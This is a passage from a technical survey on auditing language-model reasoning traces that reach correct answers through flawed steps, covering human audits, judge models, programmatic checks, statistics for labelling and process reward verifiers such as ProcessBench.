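| A false fact from outside the question | 1 | 20% |
| A false fact or an invalid inference, counted where it arises | 1, 5 | 40% |
| Any statement that is false or that its stated reason does not support | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 80% |
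| The same, leaving out anything the model later withdraws | 5 | 20% |

Hu and colleagues' procedure would count none of the five, because the final answer is right. If that answer had been wrong, they would have asked the model separately how many feet are in a yard. Step 4 suggests the model would have answered 3, which would make step 1 a context-sensitive error.

None of these labels determines whether the trace is faithful. One test, as in the wire problem, would be to change a number (here, 27 to 30 in step 4), delete step 5, and see whether the model answers 25 or still answers 22.

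## Auditing traces whose final answer is correct

Labelling every step by hand is slow, so most evaluations only compare the final answer with a reference. This misses any invalid step that happens to lead to a correct answer. Wei and colleagues looked for such cases by reading 50 random GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA 137B had answered correctly. They report in the main text that two of the 50 were right by coincidence, but in the appendix they report only one.

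In the published case, 36 penguins are sunbathing in the snow. A third go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The model calculated that a third of 36 is 12, did the same for the second group and answered 12. It never subtracted either group from 36, and its answer is right only because all three groups are the same size. If a quarter of the penguins had gone into the cave, the same approach would have given 9, but the correct answer would have been 15.

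The count also depends on how strict the reader is. Wei and colleagues accepted five other traces with minor imperfections. One uses "60 - 1/3 = 40" to mean subtracting a third of 60, and another includes the false statement that guests ate the 14 pieces of pie that were left over. A reader who rejected every false statement would fail at least five of the 50 traces.

### Why a flawed trace can end in the right answer

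Wei and colleagues point out that it is hard to hit the right number by coincidence when the answer is open-ended. They warn that multiple-choice and yes/no questions make this much more likely. A simple model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that sound traces always give the right answer, that a share *f* of all traces is flawed, and that a flawed trace still gives the right answer with probability *c*. The share of correct answers with a flawed trace is then

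$$\frac{fc}{1-f+fc}$$

| | Flawed traces are right 5% of the time | Flawed traces are right 25% of the time (a guess among four options) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of traces are flawed | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 80% of traces are flawed | 17% | 50% |

A correct answer is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning on easy, open-ended questions and poor evidence on hard questions with few options.

Flawed traces can also do much better than guessing. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers. Four people read its solutions to competition problems and found six ways in which flawed reasoning led to a right answer:

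| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | 34 | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0, but *x* turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that a rule always holds |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writes the correct *x* = 1003 after some confused steps, without deriving it |
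| Unproven assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 | Gets *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

These flaws differ a lot in seriousness. One extra line would fix the failure to rule out *x* = 0, whereas cancelling digits almost always gives a wrong answer.

The miracle steps suggest that the model sometimes has the answer before it has a derivation. To test this, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any steps and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with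 miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws.

Mang and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised some of the answers during training. This fits the results, but the model could also have narrowed down the answer through calculations it didn't write. With only 21 miracle steps in the sample, chance may account for part of the difference between 83% and 63%.

### Advani's audit of three small models

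*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports a far larger problem than Wei and colleagues did. The study covers 10,734 traces from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which date from 2023 and 2024. The questions came from GSM8K, ARC and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

Three larger language models acted as judges and scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). The average over a trace is its Reasoning Integrity Score, and Advani called a trace flawed if it scored below 0.8. The table gives the share of correct answers with a flawed trace:

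| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 67.9% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

The headline range of 50% to 69% comes from the three models' averages. Advani suggests that Qwen has the highest rate because it writes longer traces, which leave more room for errors.

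Advani also compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with three alternatives: supplying evidence with the question, asking the model to review its reasoning after solving the problem, and asking it to verify each step as it went. Advani measured their effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

Supplying evidence raised the scores by 0.41 on average. The effect was 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA, 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K, and close to zero on ARC. Self-critique and step-by-step verification lowered the scores in 78% of the comparisons, by 0.14 and 0.15 on average.

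The harm from self-critique is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random trace with self-critique would score higher than a random ordinary trace 46% of the time. For the largest gain from evidence, the trace with evidence would score higher 74% of the time. Advani attributes the harm to "pseudo-reflection", in which a small model writes text that looks like a review but adds new mistakes.

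To see what changed, Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type:

| Type of error | Ordinary prompt | With evidence | With self-critique | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation (wrong arithmetic, numbers or use of facts) | 60.3% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Hallucination (fabricated information) | 25.2% | 29.7% | 27.2% | 27.9% |
| Logical leap (invalid inference) | 14.3% | 17.6% | 16.7% | 16.0% |

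Advani's data don't show that evidence caused any new hallucinations, although Advani concludes that it prevents calculation errors but increases hallucinations and logical leaps. The data give each type's share of the errors, not the number of errors. If evidence removed about a quarter of the calculation errors and changed nothing else, every 100 errors under the ordinary prompt would fall to about 84, of which 53% would be calculation errors, 30% hallucinations and 17% logical leaps. These shares almost exactly match the published column.

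### Is the 50% to 69% figure right?

Averaging the step scores makes the result depend on the length of the trace. One wrong step in four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one in five gives exactly 0.8, which passes, as do two in ten. The penguin trace would also pass, with a score of 0.83, if each of its six sentences is a step and only the last is wrong. An audit for invalid reasoning should flag a trace if the argument depends on any invalid step.

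Advani chose the cut-off of 0.8 after trying values from 0.7 to 0.9. Finding the best cut-off requires traces whose true status is known, but the study describes no human labels of that kind. The opening example is also a poor illustration of hidden errors. An imagined model finds 15% of 80 by writing 80 × 0.2 = 12, and Advani objects only that it should have used 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the trace also contains an arithmetic error that cancels the first error and that a calculator would expose.

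The experiment also used ideal evidence. For HotpotQA, Advani supplied the sentences that support the answer, and for GSM8K and ARC, a breakdown of the reference solution. A real search system would often return something less useful, so Advani describes the gains as an upper limit. According to the supplement, the judges decided whether a "context" supported each step. If that context was the supplied evidence, a model could raise its score by copying it, even without reasoning better.

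The main text and the supplement describe different procedures:

| | Main text | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Score for a step | 0, 0.5 or 1 | yes or no |
| Sampling of traces | greedy | random, at the provider's default setting |
| Sorting of errors | by hand | by a judge model |

It is therefore unclear which judges and which scale produced the results. The difference could matter a great deal, because the yes/no prompt accepts a step only if the context "fully and correctly" supports it. A valid step that takes a different route from the reference solution could fail this test. If the judge wrongly rejected 18% of valid steps, independently of each other, it would flag 55% of sound four-step traces, which is close to Advani's GSM8K average of 55.4%.

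Human labels suggest a much lower rate. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the first error in solutions by 12 models, including the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that Advani used. Among 200 GSM8K solutions with correct answers, the experts found an error in only 7, or 3.5%. They accepted every step in 28 of the 200 that came from those two models. Even if the two models had also produced all 7 flawed solutions, their flawed share would be 7 in 35, or 20%, compared with about 60% in Advani's study.

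Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because the experts could not agree on them, and some of those may have been flawed. But agreement was high on the GSM8K solutions they kept, so the discarded solutions are unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

Accuracy is another reason to doubt that so many correct answers have seriously flawed traces. In Kurtulush's tests, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 91.1% of GSM8K questions correctly with steps and 23.1% without them. If 62.7% of its correct answers had flawed traces, as Advani reports, and every wrong answer did too, about 66% of all its traces would be flawed, and 87% of those would still reach the right number. That is implausible if the flaws are serious, because the model can rarely answer these questions without usable steps. The argument is weaker for ARC, where Qwen scored 90.5% both with and without steps, so it could often be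 right whatever steps it wrote.

Advani's figures are better read as the share of correct answers with steps that the judges flagged than as the share with invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning could still be common among correct answers on HotpotQA, for which there is no comparable human check.

### Correct answers with traces that a program can check

Judges are unnecessary if a program can check every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by using iGSM, which generates artificial word problems and records exactly which quantities each step needs. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. The task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 18 + 21 gives 16.

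The researchers trained models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. In the main experiment, every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. The checking program accepts a trace if it can read the format, every quantity is defined before it is used, each step uses the right inputs, the arithmetic is correct, and the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Each row below covers 4,096 new problems.

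| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The model almost never gave a correct answer with an invalid trace on problems as long as those in its training. On problems with 23 operations, it did so 750 times. None of these traces failed because of wrong arithmetic, so a calculator would not have helped. The program could not read the format of 352 traces, and another 14 had faulty references or definitions. The other 384 looked fine on their own and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

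The answers were correct despite these errors mostly by luck. In 234 traces, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or led to the same result, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Sometimes an error cancelled out. In one problem, a second quantity is 5 more than the first, and the answer is 9 times their difference. The model got the first quantity wrong, but the difference was still 5.

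Such luck is more likely in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics because there are only 23 possible values and the answer is zero in about 15% of problems. The program also rejects traces for errors of form, such as writing a capital *U* for a quantity defined as a lowercase *u*. If we count only the traces that pass the checks of form and arithmetic but don't match the problem, the share at 23 operations falls from 31.6% to about 16%. However, the program can accept some invalid steps because it doesn't check which operation combines the inputs.

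The increase with difficulty is more likely to carry over to other models than the exact percentages are. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary models. Their experts found errors in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two are sets of olympiad-level problems.

Model size seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues found no model with a notably higher rate than the others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found fewer flawed traces among the correct AIME answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than among those of the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

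Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces swapped between unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, and for one problem about sharks and bass the trace defined quantities of canned peas and chicken wings. They still answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations correctly, largely because most of those problems were short. The models solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 20% of those with 15. A model trained to answer without a trace did slightly better overall, at 88%. The swapped traces therefore contributed nothing, and the models must have worked out the short problems internally.

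An invalid trace can still help a model. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in roughly the first 30% of each training trace. None of the resulting model's traces passed the check, but the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. The later part of each trace was still readable and evidently held useful intermediate results.

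Puduppully and colleagues did not measure whether traces are faithful, and they caution that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. They also think it is unwarranted to extrapolate directly from small models trained on artificial problems to the most capable models. The main results come from one trained model, although a second run gave almost the same share of invalid traces at 23 operations. The experiment still shows that a model trained only on valid traces can produce invalid ones on harder problems.

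### An audit procedure

The following procedure estimates how often a model's correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

1. Draw questions at random from those the model will face in use, and take one trace per question. Traces of the same question tend to share errors, so extra ones add little information. Report easy and hard questions separately.
2. Mix in some traces with wrong answers, and don't tell the labellers which are which. They may read a trace less critically if they know that its answer is right. Leave the wrong answers out of the estimate.
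3. Hide the model's name and any automatic verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge pulls labels towards it.
4. Write down what counts as a flaw, especially for skipped steps and harmless slips. Wang and colleagues counted unjustified jumps as flaws but let labellers ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer.
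5. Have at least two people label each trace independently. They can stop at the first error that the model never corrects.
6. Measure agreement before the labellers discuss anything, then ask a third person to settle the disputes.
7. Report the flawed share with a confidence interval.

Blind labelling is harder on advanced problems. Zheng and colleagues found that even their experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. One compromise is for labellers to record a first verdict before they open the solution.

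Suppose two people label 200 traces with correct answers and get these invented results:

| | B: flawed | B: sound |
|---|---|---|
| A: flawed | 30 | 10 |
| A: sound | 14 | 146 |

They agree on 176 traces, or 88%. But A calls 20% of the traces flawed and B calls 22% flawed, so they would agree on 66.8% even if they labelled at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

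$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.668}{1-0.668}\approx 0.64$$

Researchers often describe a value above 0.6 as substantial agreement, but the two labellers both flagged only 30 of the 54 traces that at least one of them flagged. Advani's judges reached a similar value, 0.657, but this appears to measure their agreement with each other rather than with people, and judges that share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong.

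If a third person decides that 10 of the 24 disputed traces are flawed, the total is 40 flawed traces out of 200, or 20%. Dropping the disputed traces would have given 30 out of 176, or 17%. Many benchmarks drop them. *LSR-Ben* (2026), for example, discarded about 15% of its solutions, mostly because three labellers could not reach a majority. This is reasonable for building a clean test set, but it can bias an estimate of how common flaws are.

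For the confidence interval, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one when the sample is small. If a share *p* of *n* traces is flawed, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If an audit finds flaws in 40 of 200 traces, the 95% Wilson interval for the flaw rate is 15% to 26%. The usual textbook formula fails when an audit finds no flaws. For 0 out of 50, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%.

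In Wei and colleagues' check of 50 traces, the Wilson interval for the rate of flawed traces is 0.4% to 10.5% if one was flawed and 1.1% to 13.5% if two were, so the conflict between their main text and appendix over the count matters less than the small sample. The interval covers only sampling error, and an unclear definition of a flaw can add just as much uncertainty.

### What a flag means when flawed traces are rare

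Reading every trace that a model produces in use is not feasible, unlike reading 200, so Advani trained a small classifier to predict which traces the judges would score below 0.8. The classifier uses a numerical summary of the text's meaning and seven simple measurements, such as the number of steps. On test data, it had 88% precision and 87% recall for flawed traces, and it ran about 100 times faster than the judges.

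Precision depends on how common flawed traces are. The study doesn't give their share of the test data, but 58%, the average for correct answers, is a reasonable assumption. Out of 1,000 traces, 580 would then be flawed, and the classifier would catch 87% of them, or about 505. For a precision of 88%, it would also have to flag about 69 of the 420 sound traces, a false positive rate of 16%.

The next table keeps the recall and the false positive rate fixed and changes only how common flawed traces are.

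| Flawed traces per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 505 | 69 | 88% |
| 200 | 174 | 131 | 57% |
| 50 | 44 | 156 | 22% |

If 5% of traces are flawed, nearly four out of five flags are false alarms. The classifier could still help someone decide which traces to read first, because a flagged trace would be about four times as likely to be flawed as a random one, and fewer than 1% of unflagged traces would be flawed. But if a system automatically rejected every flagged answer, most of the answers it rejected would have sound reasoning.

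The real precision may be lower still. The classifier learned to predict the judges' verdicts, so it will have learned their mistakes too. Advani split the data by trace, and each question could have up to 12 traces (three models and four prompts), so the same question may appear in both the training and test data. The classifier may also have learned which topics and models tend to get low scores, which would not help it find flawed traces within one topic.

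The same arithmetic also works in reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating the true share of flawed traces from the share that a detector flags:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

In the last row of the table, the classifier flags about 20% of traces. Subtracting 16.4% and dividing by 87% − 16.4% corrects the estimate to about 5%. Without this correction, an auditor would report a rate four times too high.

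The correction needs good estimates of the detector's recall and false positive rate, which come from traces that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. Too few labels also make it unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one set of corrections relied on only three human-labelled examples of one class, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

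The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with human labellers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo's software combines the judge's scores with a smaller set of human labels, and it gives no statistics if there are fewer than 15 of these labels.

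## Checking steps with calculators, logic and trained verifiers

Advani's classifier predicts a verdict on a whole trace, so it cannot identify the step that went wrong. Other automatic checks examine individual steps. The checks that need the least computation reliably recompute the arithmetic but miss every other kind of error. Checks that use language models cover far more kinds of error, but they need more computation and make more mistakes.

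### Recomputing the arithmetic

A calculator check needs only the equations in a trace. A program evaluates the left side of each equation and compares the result with what the model wrote, which takes almost no compute. Wei and colleagues used a Python program that also replaced each wrong result and carried the new number into later equations by matching the text. In one problem, LaMDA 137B had to count the thorns on 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose. It wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, and recalculating gives the correct answer, 600.

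The calculator's effect on UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters (twice the ceiling for a small model), varied widely between sets of word problems:

| Benchmark | Steps alone | Steps and calculator | Net share of wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 19.1% | 42.7% | 29% |
| ASDiv | 16.9% | 34.3% | 21% |
| SVAMP | 12.5% | 28.3% | 18% |
| GSM8K | 4.4% | 6.9% | 3% |

Many problems in the first three sets take only one or two steps. Once a model has chosen the right operation, mostly arithmetic is left, and UL2 often got that wrong. GSM8K problems usually take more steps, and about 97% of UL2's wrong answers there stayed wrong after recalculation. Those traces must have had some other fault, such as a wrong operation or a missing step.

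This doesn't mean UL2's arithmetic on GSM8K was good. Of the 50 wrong LaMDA 137B traces that Wei and colleagues read, 42% contained a calculation error, but only 8% had no other problem. In one of these traces, Jill works 50 weeks a year, teaching for 35 hours a week at $20 an hour and coaching for 15 hours a week at $30. The model calculated her coaching hours as 15 × 30 = 450 instead of 15 × 50 = 750, and also got the final sum wrong. Recalculating would fix only the sum, changing her salary from $36,500 to $48,500, but the right answer is $57,500.

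A calculator check can also reject sound reasoning. For a discount of 20 cents a gallon on 10 gallons, LaMDA wrote "20 x 10 = 2 dollars", leaving out the conversion from cents. A program that replaced the 2 with 200 would change the correct bill of $28 to −$170. Problems like this may explain why the calculator lowered PaLM 540B's score on ASDiv from 73.9% to 72.6%.

The check takes little enough compute to run on every trace, but it misses invalid steps whose arithmetic is right, as in the wire problem and many of the invalid iGSM traces.

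### Translating steps into logic

A logic solver can test whether a step follows, provided that something first translates the step into a formal language. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, gave this job to a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their system takes in the question, any source documents and the trace, and handles each step as follows:

1. The language model translates the step into first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects and their properties. If it fails repeatedly, the step counts as "untranslatable".
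2. A solver called Z3 compares the formula with everything accepted so far. If they conflict, the step is a "contradiction". If the accepted formulas imply the new one, the step passes.
3. If neither is the case, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the documents or common sense, and the solver tries again. A step that still doesn't follow is "ungrounded".

In one example, a document states that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with their parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

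| Step in the trace | Premise the system adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same facts, from the question | passes |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. | passes |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | The rule for children under 21, from the document | passes |
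| Charlie qualifies. | none | passes |

The second step becomes "age ≤ 18", which follows from the added premise because 2023 − 2005 = 18. If the language model had written "age < 18" instead, the formula would not follow, since the premise allows an age of 18. The solver would report a valid step as ungrounded unless the language model invented a premise to support it, such as a birthday late in the year. This mistake is easy to make. The published translation correctly uses ≤ in the formula, but the comment above it reads "charlie age <18".

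The opposite translation error is more dangerous. If the trace claimed that Charlie was under 18 and the translation was "age ≤ 18", the solver would certify a step that doesn't follow. In both cases, Z3 would check the formula correctly, but the formula would mistranslate the sentence.

A premise can also be true but too weak. Feng and colleagues write that their system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. But their premise sets only an upper limit on Charlie's age, and 15 is within it, so the system should label the step ungrounded. To find a contradiction, it would also need the rule's lower limit, that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one.

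Feng and colleagues compared the verdicts with the final answers. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Traces | Passed | Right answer if passed | Right answer if failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
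| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, logic puzzles | 21.8% | 76.7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, biomedicine | 22.8% | 83.1% | 76% |

The verdict is most useful on the small model's logic puzzles, where a trace that passes is about twice as likely to have the right answer. In biomedicine it makes little difference, and most of the traces that failed had correct answers. Nobody labelled the individual steps, so the figures don't show how often the system judged them correctly. The system also takes a lot of compute, because each step can take several calls to a large model.

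*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how often formal checks fail because of bad translation. Claude models wrote each step of a mathematical proof twice, once in English and once for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Another Claude model then looked for errors in the English version of 99 proofs without seeing their labels, which were based mainly on Lean's results. It found an error in only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found none in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. If the checking model is reliable, passing Lean's check is strong evidence that a proof is sound, while failing it often reflects only a bad translation.

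### Looking for contradictions between steps

It is cheaper to skip the translation and compare the sentences directly. A natural language inference classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two early sets of metrics, ROSCOE (2022) and ReCEval (2023), used such classifiers to score reasoning. A recent version by Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, looks only for contradictions between neighbouring sentences. For a trace of *n* sentences, the score is

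$$1-\frac{\text{number of neighbouring pairs that contradict each other}}{n-1}$$

A five-sentence trace with one contradictory pair therefore scores 0.75. A single sentence scores 1 by convention. A model's final score is the average over its traces.

An accurate classifier would give PaLM 62B's solution to the wire problem a perfect score, because none of its sentences contradicts the one before. The score also doesn't take into account the question or contradictions between sentences further apart.

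Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on 975 questions. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest coherence score (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). Across all 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was close to zero (−0.083).

They interpret this as evidence that coherence and correctness are largely separate, but the classifier may be unreliable on mathematics. DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.4% of GSM8K questions correctly and had a coherence score of 0.680, which means the classifier flagged about a third of the neighbouring pairs in a typical trace. Real contradictions are unlikely to be that common in solutions that are nearly all correct. More likely, the classifier mistakes change for contradiction. For example, it could flag "Jean has 30 lollipops" and "She has 28 left" as contradictory, although both are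 true at different points in a story where Jean eats two.

The classifier is small enough to run on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. Its score may help find a trace that openly contradicts itself, but a high score is almost no evidence that the reasoning is valid. Requiring each step to be entailed would be stricter, but it would reject many valid steps that leave out a routine premise.

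### Where trained verifiers get their labels

A process reward model is trained on examples to score each step of a trace. It takes the question and the steps as input, and a program then flags the first step that scores below a threshold. What the model learns to recognise depends on the source of its training labels.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels. People can mark a step as wrong even if the final answer is right, but labelling on this scale is expensive.

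Math-Shepherd, a method from Wang and colleagues, needs only the final answers to label each step. A language model writes several continuations after the step, and the label is the share that reach the right answer. The ribbon problem from the labelling procedure, where the answer is 22, can illustrate this with invented counts.

| The trace so far ends with | Model that continues it | Continuations that reach 22 | Label |
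|---|---|---|---|
| "Three yards are 108 inches." | either model | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| "A yard is 4 feet." | one that seldom corrects itself | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| "A yard is 4 feet." | one that often corrects itself | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

The same false statement about yards gets a low label from one model and a high label from the other. If a model reaches the right answer from a sound trace with probability *s*, and repairs a bad step with probability *r*, the expected label for the bad step is about *rs*. When *s* is 80%, the expected label for a valid step is 80%, while a bad step gets 8% from a model that repairs one error in ten and 72% from a model that repairs nine in ten. As a model gets better at repairing errors, its labels separate good steps from bad ones less clearly. The labels measure how likely that model is to reach the right answer from the trace, which can help guide a search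 but isn't the same as validity.

Lucky continuations also cause labeling errors. If a continuation from a bad step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight will. Accepting any step with at least one successful continuation would therefore label about a third of such bad steps as correct. On hard problems, a valid step can get a label of zero because the model cannot finish the solution.

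Zheng and colleagues similarly object that the labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit another model's steps. They add that correct answers reached through invalid steps inflate the labels.

### What a ProcessBench score means

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 mathematical solutions, to test verifiers directly against expert labels. The verifier has to name the first step with an error or report that there is none. Steps after the first error aren't scored, because it is often unclear whether a step that correctly builds on a wrong number should count as wrong.

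In one case, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. It correctly subtracted 360 to get 208, but then claimed that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ) and got 28 instead of 152. A calculator that checked only the arithmetic would miss the first error, the false identity, because 180 − 208 is −28.

Zheng and colleagues combine two accuracies into one score, called F1:

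$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}}+a_{\text{sound}}}$$

Here *a* with the subscript "flawed" is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the first wrong step, and *a* with the subscript "sound" is the share of sound solutions it accepts. This F1 is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, whereas the usual F1 combines precision and recall. It is low if either accuracy is low, so a verifier that accepted every solution would score zero. On the Omni-MATH problems, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct accepted 96.3% of the sound solutions but located only 19.0% of the first errors. The ordinary average of the two is about 58%, but the F1 is 31.7.

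### How good small verifiers have become

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the human labels in PRM800K and got the best result for a verifier with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Their model scored 83.0, close to Claude Sonnet 5 (84.9) and above GPT-5.6 Sol (79.8).

The table's scores for Llama, Math-Shepherd, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and o1-mini come from tests by Zheng and colleagues (2024). The score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B comes from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), and the score for ActPRM-X is an average of figures in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). Zhang, Jiao and colleagues developed GPRM-4B in *GPRM* (2026).

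| Verifier | Parameters | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | general model | 5.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 7 billion | trained on estimated labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | general model | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 7 billion | trained on human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7 billion | trained on step labels | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | general model, in thinking mode | 74.3 |
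| GPRM-4B | 4 billion | trained to write an analysis of each step | 74.3 |
| ActPRM-X | 7 billion | further training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with PRM800K | 4 billion | trained on human labels, in thinking mode | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | undisclosed | general model | 84.9 |
| o1-mini | undisclosed | general model | 87.9 |

Differences of a few points between studies mean little because the studies used different prompts. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, has the highest score here, but Zheng and colleagues asked models only for the position of the first error, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a label on every step. The benchmark's labels may also contain mistakes, which would limit any verifier's score.

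In Zheng and colleagues' tests, verifiers trained on human labels beat those trained on estimated labels by 25 points, although part of that gap is due to the human-label verifier's stronger base model. Estimated labels also did worse in comparisons under matched conditions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for a verifier trained on automatically inferred labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) found that labels from sampled continuations did worse than labels based on how far a step moves the model towards the known answer.

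Reasoning before judging also seems to help a great deal. Without any training as a verifier, Qwen3-4B matched or beat most of the specialised models in the table. However, each check takes more computation because Qwen3-4B has to generate its reasoning first, while a conventional process reward model can score the steps as it processes them.

Zhang and colleagues' verifier, GPRM, judges each step using its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the steps that come afterwards. In their tests, a verifier named the wrong step as the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps, and in 15.7% with them. They attribute the difference largely to detours, where a model tries something doubtful and later corrects it. Leaving corrected detours unflagged is sensible when checking whether the finished argument holds, but someone who wants to record every false statement would still want them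 flagged.

Their claim of a 5.4-point lead on ProcessBench warrants caution because it matches the gap between their 14-billion-parameter version and R-PRM, a verifier half the size. Their 4-billion-parameter version only ties with GenPRM-7B, another rival.

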